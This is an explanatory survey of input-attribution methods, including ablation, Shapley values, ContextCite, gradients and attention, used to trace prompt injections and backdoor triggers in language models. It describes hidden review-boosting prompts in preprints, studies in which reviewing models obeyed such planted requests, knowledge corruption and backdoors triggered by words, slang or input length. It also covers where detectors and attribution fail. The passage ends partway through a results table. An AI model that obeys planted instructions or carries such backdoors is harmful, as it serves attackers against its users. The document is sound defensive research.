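# Input attribution for locating hidden triggers and injected instructions

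## What does it mean to locate the text behind a bad output?

Input attribution means scoring each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers developed it to explain the predictions of machine-learning models in general. Large language models (LLMs) now read web pages, emails and documents for their users, and security researchers use attribution more narrowly, to find the words in a model's input that caused it to produce something it should not have.

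In a simple case from academic publishing, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported on 17 preprints that contained instructions to AI tools, with lead authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were one to three sentences long and asked for a favourable review. White type or a tiny font hid them from human referees. A co-author at KAIST in South Korea called the insertion inappropriate, but another at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a counter to reviewers who let AI do their work. *Nature* separately found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*.

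When one of these papers gets a glowing AI-written review, the white text hidden in it may not be the cause. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) took two papers that a conference had rejected, added one of the real hidden prompts, and had GPT-4o review each version five times. Without the prompt, GPT-4o already rated both papers highly, at an average of 8.3 and 8 out of 10. With it, the first paper's average rose to 8.7, the second's stayed at 8, and the reviews still listed weaknesses.

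A larger test, reported in Keuper (2025), *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, gave more mixed results. Ten models reviewed 1,000 conference submissions with and without a short planted request for high scores. The share of papers that GPT-5-mini rated borderline accept or better rose from 54% to 100%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it rose from 94% to 100%, so most of those papers would have had a favourable verdict anyway. Yet a planted request for low scores reduced Gemini's acceptance rate to zero, so the model could follow planted requests. The request did not always reach the model, because tools that read the page as an image dropped the white text, while tools that extract a PDF's underlying text passed it on.

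### Influence and appearance

To say that a line "drove" a review, one needs some way to compare the review with what the model would otherwise have written. The way a language model generates text provides one. The model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response *y* to an input *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and on the response so far:

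P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

One method deletes a span (a run of consecutive tokens, such as a sentence or a passage, scored as one unit) and measures how far the probability of the same response falls. Other methods use gradients or the model's attention weights. Attention carries information between tokens. At each layer, several attention heads give every available token a weight for how much it feeds into the representation of the current token, and the weights in each head sum to one.

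A filter judges text by its appearance, such as whether it is garbled, resembles known attacks, or reads like an instruction where none belongs. Attribution instead measures how the text affected one particular output. The hidden prompt in the test by Collu and colleagues clearly looks hostile, and a filter would be right to flag it, though it barely moved the ratings. Conversely, in an attack called knowledge corruption, an attacker plants false statements in a database that a model consults. Such a passage may determine the answer even if it contains no instruction.

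Text can have a high attribution score without being malicious. The user's question and the honest content of a document both influence the output, and even hidden instructions can have a legitimate purpose. The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid instructions in every submission to catch reviewers who used LLMs after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that each instruction told a model to include two phrases in its review, and that the organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. If a review contained both phrases, a model had almost certainly included them because of the instruction. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They flagged 795 reviews and rejected 497 papers.

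NeurIPS 2026, another large conference, did much the same. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a side effect. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found hidden instructions in a paper he was refereeing but wrongly assumed the authors had put them there, so he at first rejected the paper. He reversed his decision after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

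### Three kinds of hostile text

The attacks that attribution might help with differ mainly in what the attacker controls. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers' capabilities into control of training data, control of the model, the ability to query the model, and control of resources the model will read.

| Hostile text | What the attacker controls | How the text gets into the input | Intended effect |
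| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor trigger | Some training data, or the weights | Anyone may supply it, knowingly or not | The model switches to behaviour the attacker chose in advance |
| Jailbreak suffix | Their own queries | The attacker is the user and types it | A safety-trained model complies with a harmful request |
| Indirect prompt injection | A web page, email, document or tool result | The model reads it while working for someone else | The model carries out the attacker's task |

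A backdoor attacker shapes the model's weights, so the link between trigger and behaviour exists before anyone types a prompt. The trigger can therefore be an ordinary word with no special meaning to a reader. Jailbreakers and prompt injectors work only through text. If the model is open, they may still use knowledge of its weights to design that text, and most studies of defences assume they have this knowledge. Injection is possible because, as NIST notes, an LLM does not receive data and instructions through separate channels. A sentence in a web page reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. The hidden review prompts are prompt injections, and *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) classifies them that way.

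Jailbreaks and injections normally involve some stretch of text that can be found, but backdoor triggers may not. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 poisoned models, with triggers that include a single token, a short phrase, a set of expressions that all refer to the same politician, and a style of slang. Another trigger has no marker word, and the model turns negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain well-known person. A slang style is spread over the whole prompt, so the trigger span can be identified only loosely, if at all. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, and its attack succeeded about 91% of the time on average with only 90 poisoned training samples. Methods that score spans cannot locate this trigger because every token contributes to the length and no particular span is responsible.

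### Finding, removing and restoring

Detection determines whether an input contains hostile text, while localization identifies which span is hostile. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for web pages and gives two reasons to locate the injection. If it is in a comment, an investigator can trace the account that posted it, and the page's owner can delete the comment and keep the rest of the page.

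*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why running a detector on smaller and smaller pieces of a document is a poor way to locate an injection. Any stretch that contains the injection counts as contaminated, including the entire document, so the search has to find the shortest such stretch. Searching word by word calls the detector so often that its errors accumulate. Detectors built for whole documents are also less accurate on fragments. And an injected prompt often has two parts, an instruction and some data for it to act on, while detectors mostly respond to the instruction.

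After localization, removal deletes the flagged text, while recovery restores the clean input so that the model can do the original task properly. Deleting only the instruction may be enough to stop the attack, but it leaves the attacker's data in the document, so a summary of that document will still be inaccurate.

Different people need different parts of this. A live filter handles every input before the model answers, and its purpose is to remove malicious text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) drops the sentences that are incompatible with the trusted instruction and keeps the benign ones before generating a response. Nobody has to learn which sentence was at fault. *RedVisor* (2026) lists answering as if the adversarial content were absent and naming the adversarial segments as separate goals, and a system could meet the first but not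 the second.

A forensic investigator starts with an output already known to be bad and works backwards to the spans that led to it, a task researchers call context traceback. Attribution suits this task because there is a definite output to explain and time to explain it. In *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a developer may have noticed the bad output in testing, a user may have complained, or a fact-checking system or a detector may have flagged it. Its test cases include a paper with a hidden review prompt. If the output came from a closed model whose internals are out of reach, the investigator can feed the same input and output to an open surrogate model and compute the attribution scores there. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise places attribution after detection, since something has to establish that the output is suspect before anyone can ask which text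 is responsible.

A model auditor is in the hardest position. The auditor in Hughes and colleagues' benchmark has the weights and knows what sort of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor. Most importantly, the auditor has no triggered input. Attribution scores the parts of an input, so it cannot be used to locate a trigger until someone finds a prompt that sets off the behaviour.

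### How the studies keep score

When a method returns a set of spans, precision is the share of those spans that are hostile, and recall is the share of all hostile spans that the method returned. Both depend on how many spans the method may return. In many of the *AttnTrace* tests, Wang and colleagues planted three malicious passages in a context and took the five highest-scoring passages as the method's output. At least two of the five had to be wrong, so precision could not exceed 0.60. The precision of 0.59 against one knowledge-corruption attack, which may look mediocre, was therefore close to the maximum, and recall in the same test was 0.99. When a context contains more than five hostile passages, returning only five keeps recall below 1 instead.

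Span counts are too coarse to show whether a method found the exact words. Jia and colleagues compare the text that a method returns with the true injection. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the returned text, recall is its length divided by the length of the true injection, and the score is their harmonic mean. A method that returns a 40-word passage containing all of a 20-word injection gets a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a score of about 0.67. Jia and colleagues also report precision and recall over individual words, and embedding similarity, which compares the two texts using vectors that represent their meaning and so gives credit for near misses.

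Detectors need a different pair of metrics. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of contaminated inputs that it misses. Neither is very informative alone. On two collections of long documents, Zou and colleagues found that DataSentinel, an LLM fine-tuned to spot injections, had a false negative rate of 0.00 but a false positive rate of 1.00, because it flagged everything. PIGuard, another fine-tuned detector, flagged nothing in the same collections, so its rates were reversed. Even a small false positive rate is a problem for a live filter, because most traffic is clean. If one document in a thousand contains an injection, a filter that catches every injection but wrongly flags 1% of clean documents raises about ten false alarms for each real one.

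Many studies report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random contaminated input above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still misclassify many inputs. Wang and colleagues tested AttentionTracker, a detector based on shifts in attention, on long contexts. Its AUROC was 1.0 against three of six attacks, so some threshold would have separated clean from contaminated inputs almost without error. But the threshold in use, chosen on a different attack, flagged 13% of the clean inputs. Jia and colleagues likewise found it hard to choose the attribution score above which a segment should count as hostile.

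The last and most practical measure is to remove the text that the method flagged, run the model again, and compare the attack success rate before and after. In one *AttnTrace* test on injected instructions, the rate fell from 0.86 to 0.01. The rate after removal should also be compared with the rate when there is no attack, which is not always zero. On a question-answering task with planted falsehoods, the success rate fell from 0.49 to 0.04, but the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer at a rate of 0.06 even with nothing planted. A method that removes too much text can also achieve a low rate, since deleting the whole document would defeat the attack. The rate should therefore be reported with precision, or with a check that the model can still do its original task using the remaining text.

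## How do gradients, ablation and attention score the input?

To attribute an output, an investigator first has to turn it into a number, usually the log-probability of the response y given the input x, log P(y | x). A response of a hundred tokens can have a probability far below one in a billion. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, which keeps such small numbers comparable.

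Often only part of a response is bad. A summary of a web page might be accurate except for one sentence that recommends a fraudulent site. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore let the investigator pick a statement and score only its tokens, given the context, the query and the response up to that point. Another option is to contrast two responses:

log P(y_bad | x) − log P(y_good | x)

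*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of contrast between two responses to find the tokens that make toxic or untruthful answers more likely. Text that raises the probability of both responses, such as the user's question, largely cancels out.

Scoring a late part of the response can understate the prompt's influence. Suppose a planted instruction makes a model write "Click the link below" and then a link. If the investigator deletes the instruction but keeps those four words, the link remains likely. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by measuring how much each generated token depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated token, then adding up the influence along every path back to the prompt.

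This section concerns what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call contributive attribution, which looks for text that caused a statement. Corroborative attribution instead looks for text that supports the statement, as a citation does. Text can cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads a sentence and writes something that nothing in the context supports. Tracing an attack is a contributive task, because an instruction to praise a product need not contain any evidence about the product.

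### Removing spans

Ablation tests influence directly. The leave-one-out score of span *i* is

LOOᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x without span i)

or the same difference in log-probabilities. The model processes the shortened input followed by the original response, and a single forward pass gives the probability of every token in that response. With *n* spans, the method needs *n* such passes plus one for the full input.

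Single-span scoring does the opposite, keeping one span and removing all the others:

Singleᵢ = P(y | span i alone) − P(y | no spans)

Leave-one-out and single-span scores can each miss text that contributes to the output, as *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with short examples. In one, a user asks when a television series returns, and the context contains a planted instruction to output a certain date and an honest sentence that gives the same date. Removing either changes little because the other still produces the answer, so both get low leave-one-out scores. In the other example, one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither passage alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so single-span scoring misses both.

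A made-up example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose an attacker plants two spans, and the probability of the bad response is 0.01 with neither span and 0.90 with both. With just one span, the probability is 0.88 if either is enough to cause the bad response, but still 0.01 if the attack requires both.

| Score of each span | Either span suffices | The attack requires both |
| --- | --- | --- |
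| Leave-one-out | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 |
| Single-span | 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.87 | 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 |
| Shapley | (0.87 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.445 | (0 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.445 |

The Shapley value in the last row comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the spans are the players. Imagine adding them to an empty context one at a time and recording how much each raises the probability of the response. A span's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. When either span suffices, whichever comes first adds 0.87 and the second adds only 0.02, and each span comes first in half of the orders. In general, if *N* is the set of all *n* spans and v(R) is the probability of the response when the context contains only the spans in *R*,

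φᵢ = Σ over all R ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

Shapley values identify both spans in both cases, but each span scores 0.445 either way, so an investigator cannot tell from the scores whether deleting one span would stop the attack. The values always add up to the total change in probability, here 0.89, so adding interchangeable planted spans lowers each one's score. Five such spans would get 0.178 each.

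The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation covers every subset of spans, and 200 passages have about 10⁶⁰ subsets. The standard shortcut samples random orders, but each order still takes about one forward pass per passage, so 20 orders of 200 passages take about 4,000 passes. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes exact values quickly by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour lookup, which predicts each response token from the tokens that follow similar passages in the context. The scores are exact for the lookup, so they are weaker evidence about the language model that wrote the response.

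### Fitting a simpler model

ContextCite needs far fewer passes than Shapley sampling. It adapts LIME, an older method that explains a complicated model's behaviour around one input by fitting a simple model to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the spans, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Compute the probability *p* of the original response given only that subset, and convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.
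3. Repeat for a few dozen subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which spans were present:

logit P(y | subset) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the subset includes span *i* and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is the span's attribution score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This works because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations to explain an answer about Antarctic weather that Llama-3-8B had drawn from 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

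The two planted spans above don't add up in this way. A least-squares fit to all four combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives each span a weight of 3.40 whether either span suffices or both are necessary, so the weights don't distinguish the two cases any more than the Shapley values do. The fitted model's errors do distinguish them. With one span present, it predicts too low a probability when either suffices (0.60 instead of 0.88) and too high a probability when both are necessary (0.05 instead of 0.01).

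An investigator can check a set of scores by running new random ablations and comparing the effects the scores predict with the measured effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this comparison using the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the two. If the correlation is low, the spans probably interact, and the next step is to remove suspicious spans in pairs or groups.

### Unnatural inputs

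Every ablation method runs the model on altered text, which may be unnatural. Deleting one of ten retrieved passages leaves an ordinary context, but deleting a word from the middle of a sentence may leave nonsense, and deleting a tool result may leave an agent's request with no reply. The probability of the original response can then fall because the input is strange, regardless of what the deleted text contained. Removing random subsets makes this problem worse because it deletes about half the spans at once.

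In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for trusting a score. The score must predict the effect of changing the input (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for inputs changed in that way (validity). They argue that common substitutes for missing text, such as zero vectors and random tokens, fail the second condition. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing text in which mask tokens replace some of the words, so replacing a span with mask tokens gives it the kind of input it saw in training.

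Most chat models learn only to predict the next token and have no such mask. An investigator can instead delete the tokens, replace them with a placeholder, or block attention to them, and the scores may depend on the choice. Whole sentences or passages are safer units than single words, but they give a less exact location.

### Gradients

A gradient estimates the effect of a change without making it. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector of numbers, and calculus gives the rate at which the log-probability of the response changes as each of those numbers changes. If *eₜ* is the embedding of token *t*, the gradient is gₜ = ∂ log P(y | x) / ∂eₜ. There are two common ways to turn it into a score for a span *s*:

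Gradient norm: Σ over t in s of ‖gₜ‖₁

Gradient-times-input: Σ over t in s of gₜ · eₜ

The norm ‖gₜ‖₁ sums the absolute values of the gradient's components. This discards the sign, so a token that makes the response less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. Gradient-times-input keeps the sign, and in a linear model it would exactly equal the change from setting the embedding to zero.

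Language models are not linear, so a feature's effect can saturate, and the gradient then understates the feature's importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a small example, equivalent to the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so the feature accounts for almost all of the output. Removing the feature would show this, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve is nearly flat there.

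Saturation is a particular problem for tracing attacks. As the probability of a token approaches 1, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's final-layer scores approaches zero. A planted instruction that the model is almost certain to obey can therefore have a small gradient. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy and can change sharply between nearly identical inputs.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

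IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

*F* is the quantity to explain, and *i* indexes the components of the embeddings. The investigator sums the component scores for each token. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the saturated curve, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the correct score of 0.993.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points. On the same curve, evaluating the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.58 with five steps, 0.87 with twenty and 0.985 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calls, while Nguyen and colleagues used five steps in their language-model experiments. Completeness provides a check, because a large gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′) means the steps are too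 coarse.

The baseline is harder to choose. A black image is a natural baseline for photographs, but no embedding is as obviously empty. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros for text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) applied integrated gradients to a question-answering model and found no discernible pattern in the scores, which it tentatively attributed to the zero baseline.

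Other candidate baselines include the average embedding, the token for unknown words, the mask token, and the padding token that fills up short inputs. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against padding because its untrained embedding might lie close to some real word. It recommends the mask token, which the model learned in training to treat as a stand-in for any word. A baseline should also produce an output near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the model's output on the real input. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that, with a sequence length of 50, the model's output was 0.08 for an all-mask baseline and 0.69 for an all-padding one. With a length of one, the two were about equally bad, at 1.36 and 1.40. For chat models without a mask token, the choice of baseline remains unsettled.

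Completeness does not determine how to divide credit among inputs, either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, because the second is never the smaller one along the path from the baseline. The Shapley method gives each input half. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", but the choice matters to an investigator because integrated gradients might give a score of zero to one of two spans that an attack requires.

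### Attention

Attention weights are tempting because the model computes them anyway. In each head, every token has a query vector *q*, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and the output of the head, are

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The simplest score for a span adds up the weights on its tokens and averages them over all response tokens, heads and layers.

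One reason to be cautious about attention weights is that a token contributes its weight times its value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the marker that opens the sequence, which has no content. Tokens that draw attention regardless of their content are called attention sinks. The weights in a head have to sum to one, so when a head has nothing useful to add, putting most of the weight on a token with a small value vector keeps its effect small. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker, which has the smallest value vector.

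Discarding the first token does not fully solve the problem. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that full stops, colons and line breaks later in the text can also be sinks, so a span with a lot of punctuation may get a high average for reasons unrelated to the response. A map of attention weights also doesn't distinguish inert sinks from those that carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found that in vision models some sinks have near-zero value vectors, while others pass shared information to many positions.

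### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions before today's chat models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

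Their first test compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts, all the averages were below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention, attention's agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that agreement was lower in the recurrent network because it mixes neighbouring words into each position before applying attention, so the weight on a position reflects more than the word there. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also mix information between positions at every layer.

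In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They then built a very different set of weights that highlighted "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that neither set of weights could be said to show which words were responsible for the prediction.

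Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with all the others, so substituting arbitrary weights for each input does not produce a network that anyone could have trained. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that the existence of another does not make it false.

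They also found that making all attention weights equal barely reduced accuracy on two news datasets, so those datasets could provide little evidence about attention either way. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. They then used attention weights to guide a simpler network that considered each word without its context. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the network trained to have different attention. On one medical dataset, however, the original and the different weights did equally well.

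The reply shows that attention weights contain information about which words matter. That finding is less useful for locating an injection, which requires knowing what would happen if a span were absent. The first test bears most directly on that question, and both sides accept its results. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the related point that methods already exist for finding the most important input tokens, so advocates of using attention for this purpose need to explain why anyone should prefer it.

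### Learning which heads to use

One answer is speed. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the attention weights but learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, scores a span *s* as

AT2(s) = Σ over layers ℓ and heads h of θ(ℓ, h) × Attn(s, ℓ, h)

where Attn(s, ℓ, h) is the total attention that head *h* in layer ℓ gives to the span, averaged over the response tokens. Simple averaging would make every coefficient θ the same. AT2 instead chooses the coefficients that best predict the results of real ablations.

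One of their examples shows the difference between heads. When Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about field goals in an American football match, one head attends to the three distances in the model's answer, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. When attention is averaged over all heads, an apparently arbitrary token gets the highest score. Averaged attention also did poorly on Phi-3-mini in the earlier ContextCite experiments, though it did almost as well as ablation on Llama-3-8B.

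Training AT2 takes 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes, and each new model needs its own coefficients. After training, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, even when that includes recomputing the attention weights. Coefficients learned on general instruction-following data worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. But that data did not consist of attacks, and the heads that matter for answering a question may differ from those that matter for obeying a planted instruction. AttnTrace, the traceback method from the previous section, also uses attention weights and has its own ways of reducing the noise.

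### What a score supports about cause

The methods differ in cost, in the access they require, and in the conclusion that a high score justifies.

| Score | Passes through the model, for n spans | Access | What a high score supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm, gradient-times-input | One forward and one backward | Weights | A very small change to the span's embeddings would affect the response's probability |
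| Integrated gradients | Roughly 5 to 300 forward and backward | Weights | The span accounts for much of the difference between the baseline and the real input |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward | Probabilities of a supplied response | With everything else in place, removing the span makes the response less likely |
| Single-span | n + 1 forward, on short inputs | Probabilities of a supplied response | The span makes the response likely without help from the others |
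| Shapley, by sampling | About n forward per order | Probabilities of a supplied response | The span raises the probability on average, over contexts of every size |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward | Probabilities of a supplied response | The span raises the logit on average when about half the others are missing |
| Averaged attention | None, if the weights were saved | Attention weights | The model gave the span's positions a lot of weight, which may or may not have mattered |
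| AT2 | About 64,000 once, then less than one per response | Attention weights, plus probabilities for training | Removing the span would probably make the response less likely |

Only the ablation methods change the text and measure the result, so they give the most direct evidence of cause. Gradient and attention scores are better used to choose which spans to test by deletion. Under any of these methods, a low score is weak evidence that a span isn't a trigger or injected instruction, as the span with a leave-one-out score of 0.02 shows.

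These methods track the probability of one exact response, so a deletion that makes that response very unlikely does not show that the behaviour has gone. The model may still make the same false claim in different words. To check, the investigator has to generate new responses from the shortened input and read them.

The conclusion also applies only to the model that produced the scores. If an investigator uses an open surrogate to explain a closed model's output, deleting a span shows whether the surrogate depends on it. The closed model may have written the same response because of a different span, for instance if the surrogate follows instructions in web pages and the closed model ignores them.

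## Can attribution find a backdoor trigger?

A backdoor trigger should be one of the easier things for attribution to find, because the attacker trains the model to let one small feature of the input override everything else. The cause of the bad output is therefore strong and often compact. Most researchers have tested this on classifiers, which assign a text one of a few labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Explaining a single label avoids the difficulties of scoring a long response. Many of the classifiers are versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole text at once.

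Attribution can score the words of an input that triggers the backdoor, but an auditor who has only the model must first find such an input.

### Scoring the words of a triggered input

If inserting a word flips a classifier's label, that word should contribute more than any other to the wrong label. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, built a defence called AttDef on this assumption. It has four steps:

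1. A separate language model, ELECTRA, checks whether any word looks out of place. ELECTRA learned in training to spot words that another model had substituted. If every word looks natural, the text skips the remaining steps.
2. Relevance propagation divides the score of the predicted label among the input tokens.
3. Every token whose normalised score exceeds a threshold counts as part of a trigger.
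4. A mask token replaces those tokens, and the backdoored classifier labels the text again.

Relevance propagation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit in the network divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j* in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. A token's score is the relevance that reaches its embedding. Unlike a gradient, relevance propagation divides up the output score itself.

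Li and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could while losing at most two percentage points of accuracy on clean texts. The defender therefore needs some clean labelled data but no example of the attack. They tested AttDef on BERT classifiers for film reviews, news articles and offensive tweets. The attacks inserted either one fixed sentence or between one and five trigger words, and without a defence they succeeded on 90% to 100% of triggered texts. AttDef reduced the success rate by 48 points on average, slightly more than ONION, a defence that uses perplexity. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. When the defender also had the poisoned training data, AttDef could also mask words that scored highly in many training texts. This raised the average reduction to 80 points and the loss of clean accuracy to 2.9 points.

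AttDef was much worse at identifying the trigger than at stopping the attack. In the setting with training data, its recall was 0.65 and its precision 0.16, so about five of every six words it marked were not part of the trigger. For full-length film reviews, precision was only 0.04. Masking the wrong words does little harm to a sentiment classifier, because a review usually contains other words that express the same sentiment. But an investigator looking for the trigger would have many words to check. The first step, which uses ELECTRA, didn't reduce that number much for long texts, since it flagged 93% of clean full-length reviews, compared with 24% of clean single-sentence ones.

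### Why triggers stand out

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, had already found that triggers visibly change attention. They compared backdoored and clean sentiment classifiers, looking for heads in which most tokens attend most strongly to the same token. In a clean review, that token might be "brilliant" or a full stop. When they inserted the trigger, many of these heads in the backdoored classifiers shifted their focus to it, regardless of the rest of the review.

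On one set of film reviews, at least one head that normally focuses on sentiment words drifted in this way in 79% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. For heads that normally focus on punctuation and other separators, the figures were 86% and 1%. The gaps were similar on three other datasets.

Lyu and colleagues then disabled the drifting heads to see whether they caused the wrong labels. Accuracy on triggered texts rose from close to zero by 22 to 32 points. The drifting heads therefore account for part of the backdoor's effect, but most triggered texts still got the wrong label. The heads that focus on sentiment words drifted in roughly four out of five backdoored models, yet disabling only those heads never raised accuracy by more than 3 points. A pattern in the attention weights can be a reliable sign of a trigger while accounting for few of the wrong labels.

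Attackers can also train a model to concentrate its attention on the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an extra training objective that does this and makes the backdoor more effective.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine attention with gradients in a defence called X-GRAAD. For each token *t*, they calculate

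A(t) = Σₛ ā(s, t)

G(t) = ‖∂z / ∂eₜ‖₂

Score(t) = ( A(t) − mean of A ) × ( G(t) / mean of G )

where ā(s, t) is the attention that token *s* gives to *t*, averaged over all heads and layers, *z* is the classifier's score for the predicted label before conversion to a probability, and *eₜ* is the token's embedding. A full stop may be an attention sink with little effect on the label, and an influential word may receive little attention. Multiplying the two factors favours tokens that are high on both. In tests on news articles, the product reduced the attack success rate further than either factor alone.

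Because each token's attention weights sum to one, a text of *n* tokens has *n* units of attention in total and the mean of A is always 1. In a made-up text of 20 tokens, a trigger that receives a quarter of the attention and has six times the average gradient scores (5 − 1) × 6 = 24. The other 19 tokens share the remaining 15 units of attention, and a typical one scores (0.79 − 1) × 0.74 = −0.16.

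X-GRAAD uses the highest token score in a text as the text's anomaly score. If that score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean texts, X-GRAAD alters one or two characters in the highest-scoring tokens, and the classifier labels the text again. By design, about 5% of clean texts are also altered. Das and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier, each with three attacks and three datasets.

| Classifier | Median attack success rate after the defence | Highest attack success rate | Lowest clean accuracy |
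| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0% | 0% | 90.7% |
| DistilBERT | 0.3% | 9.0% | 88.4% |
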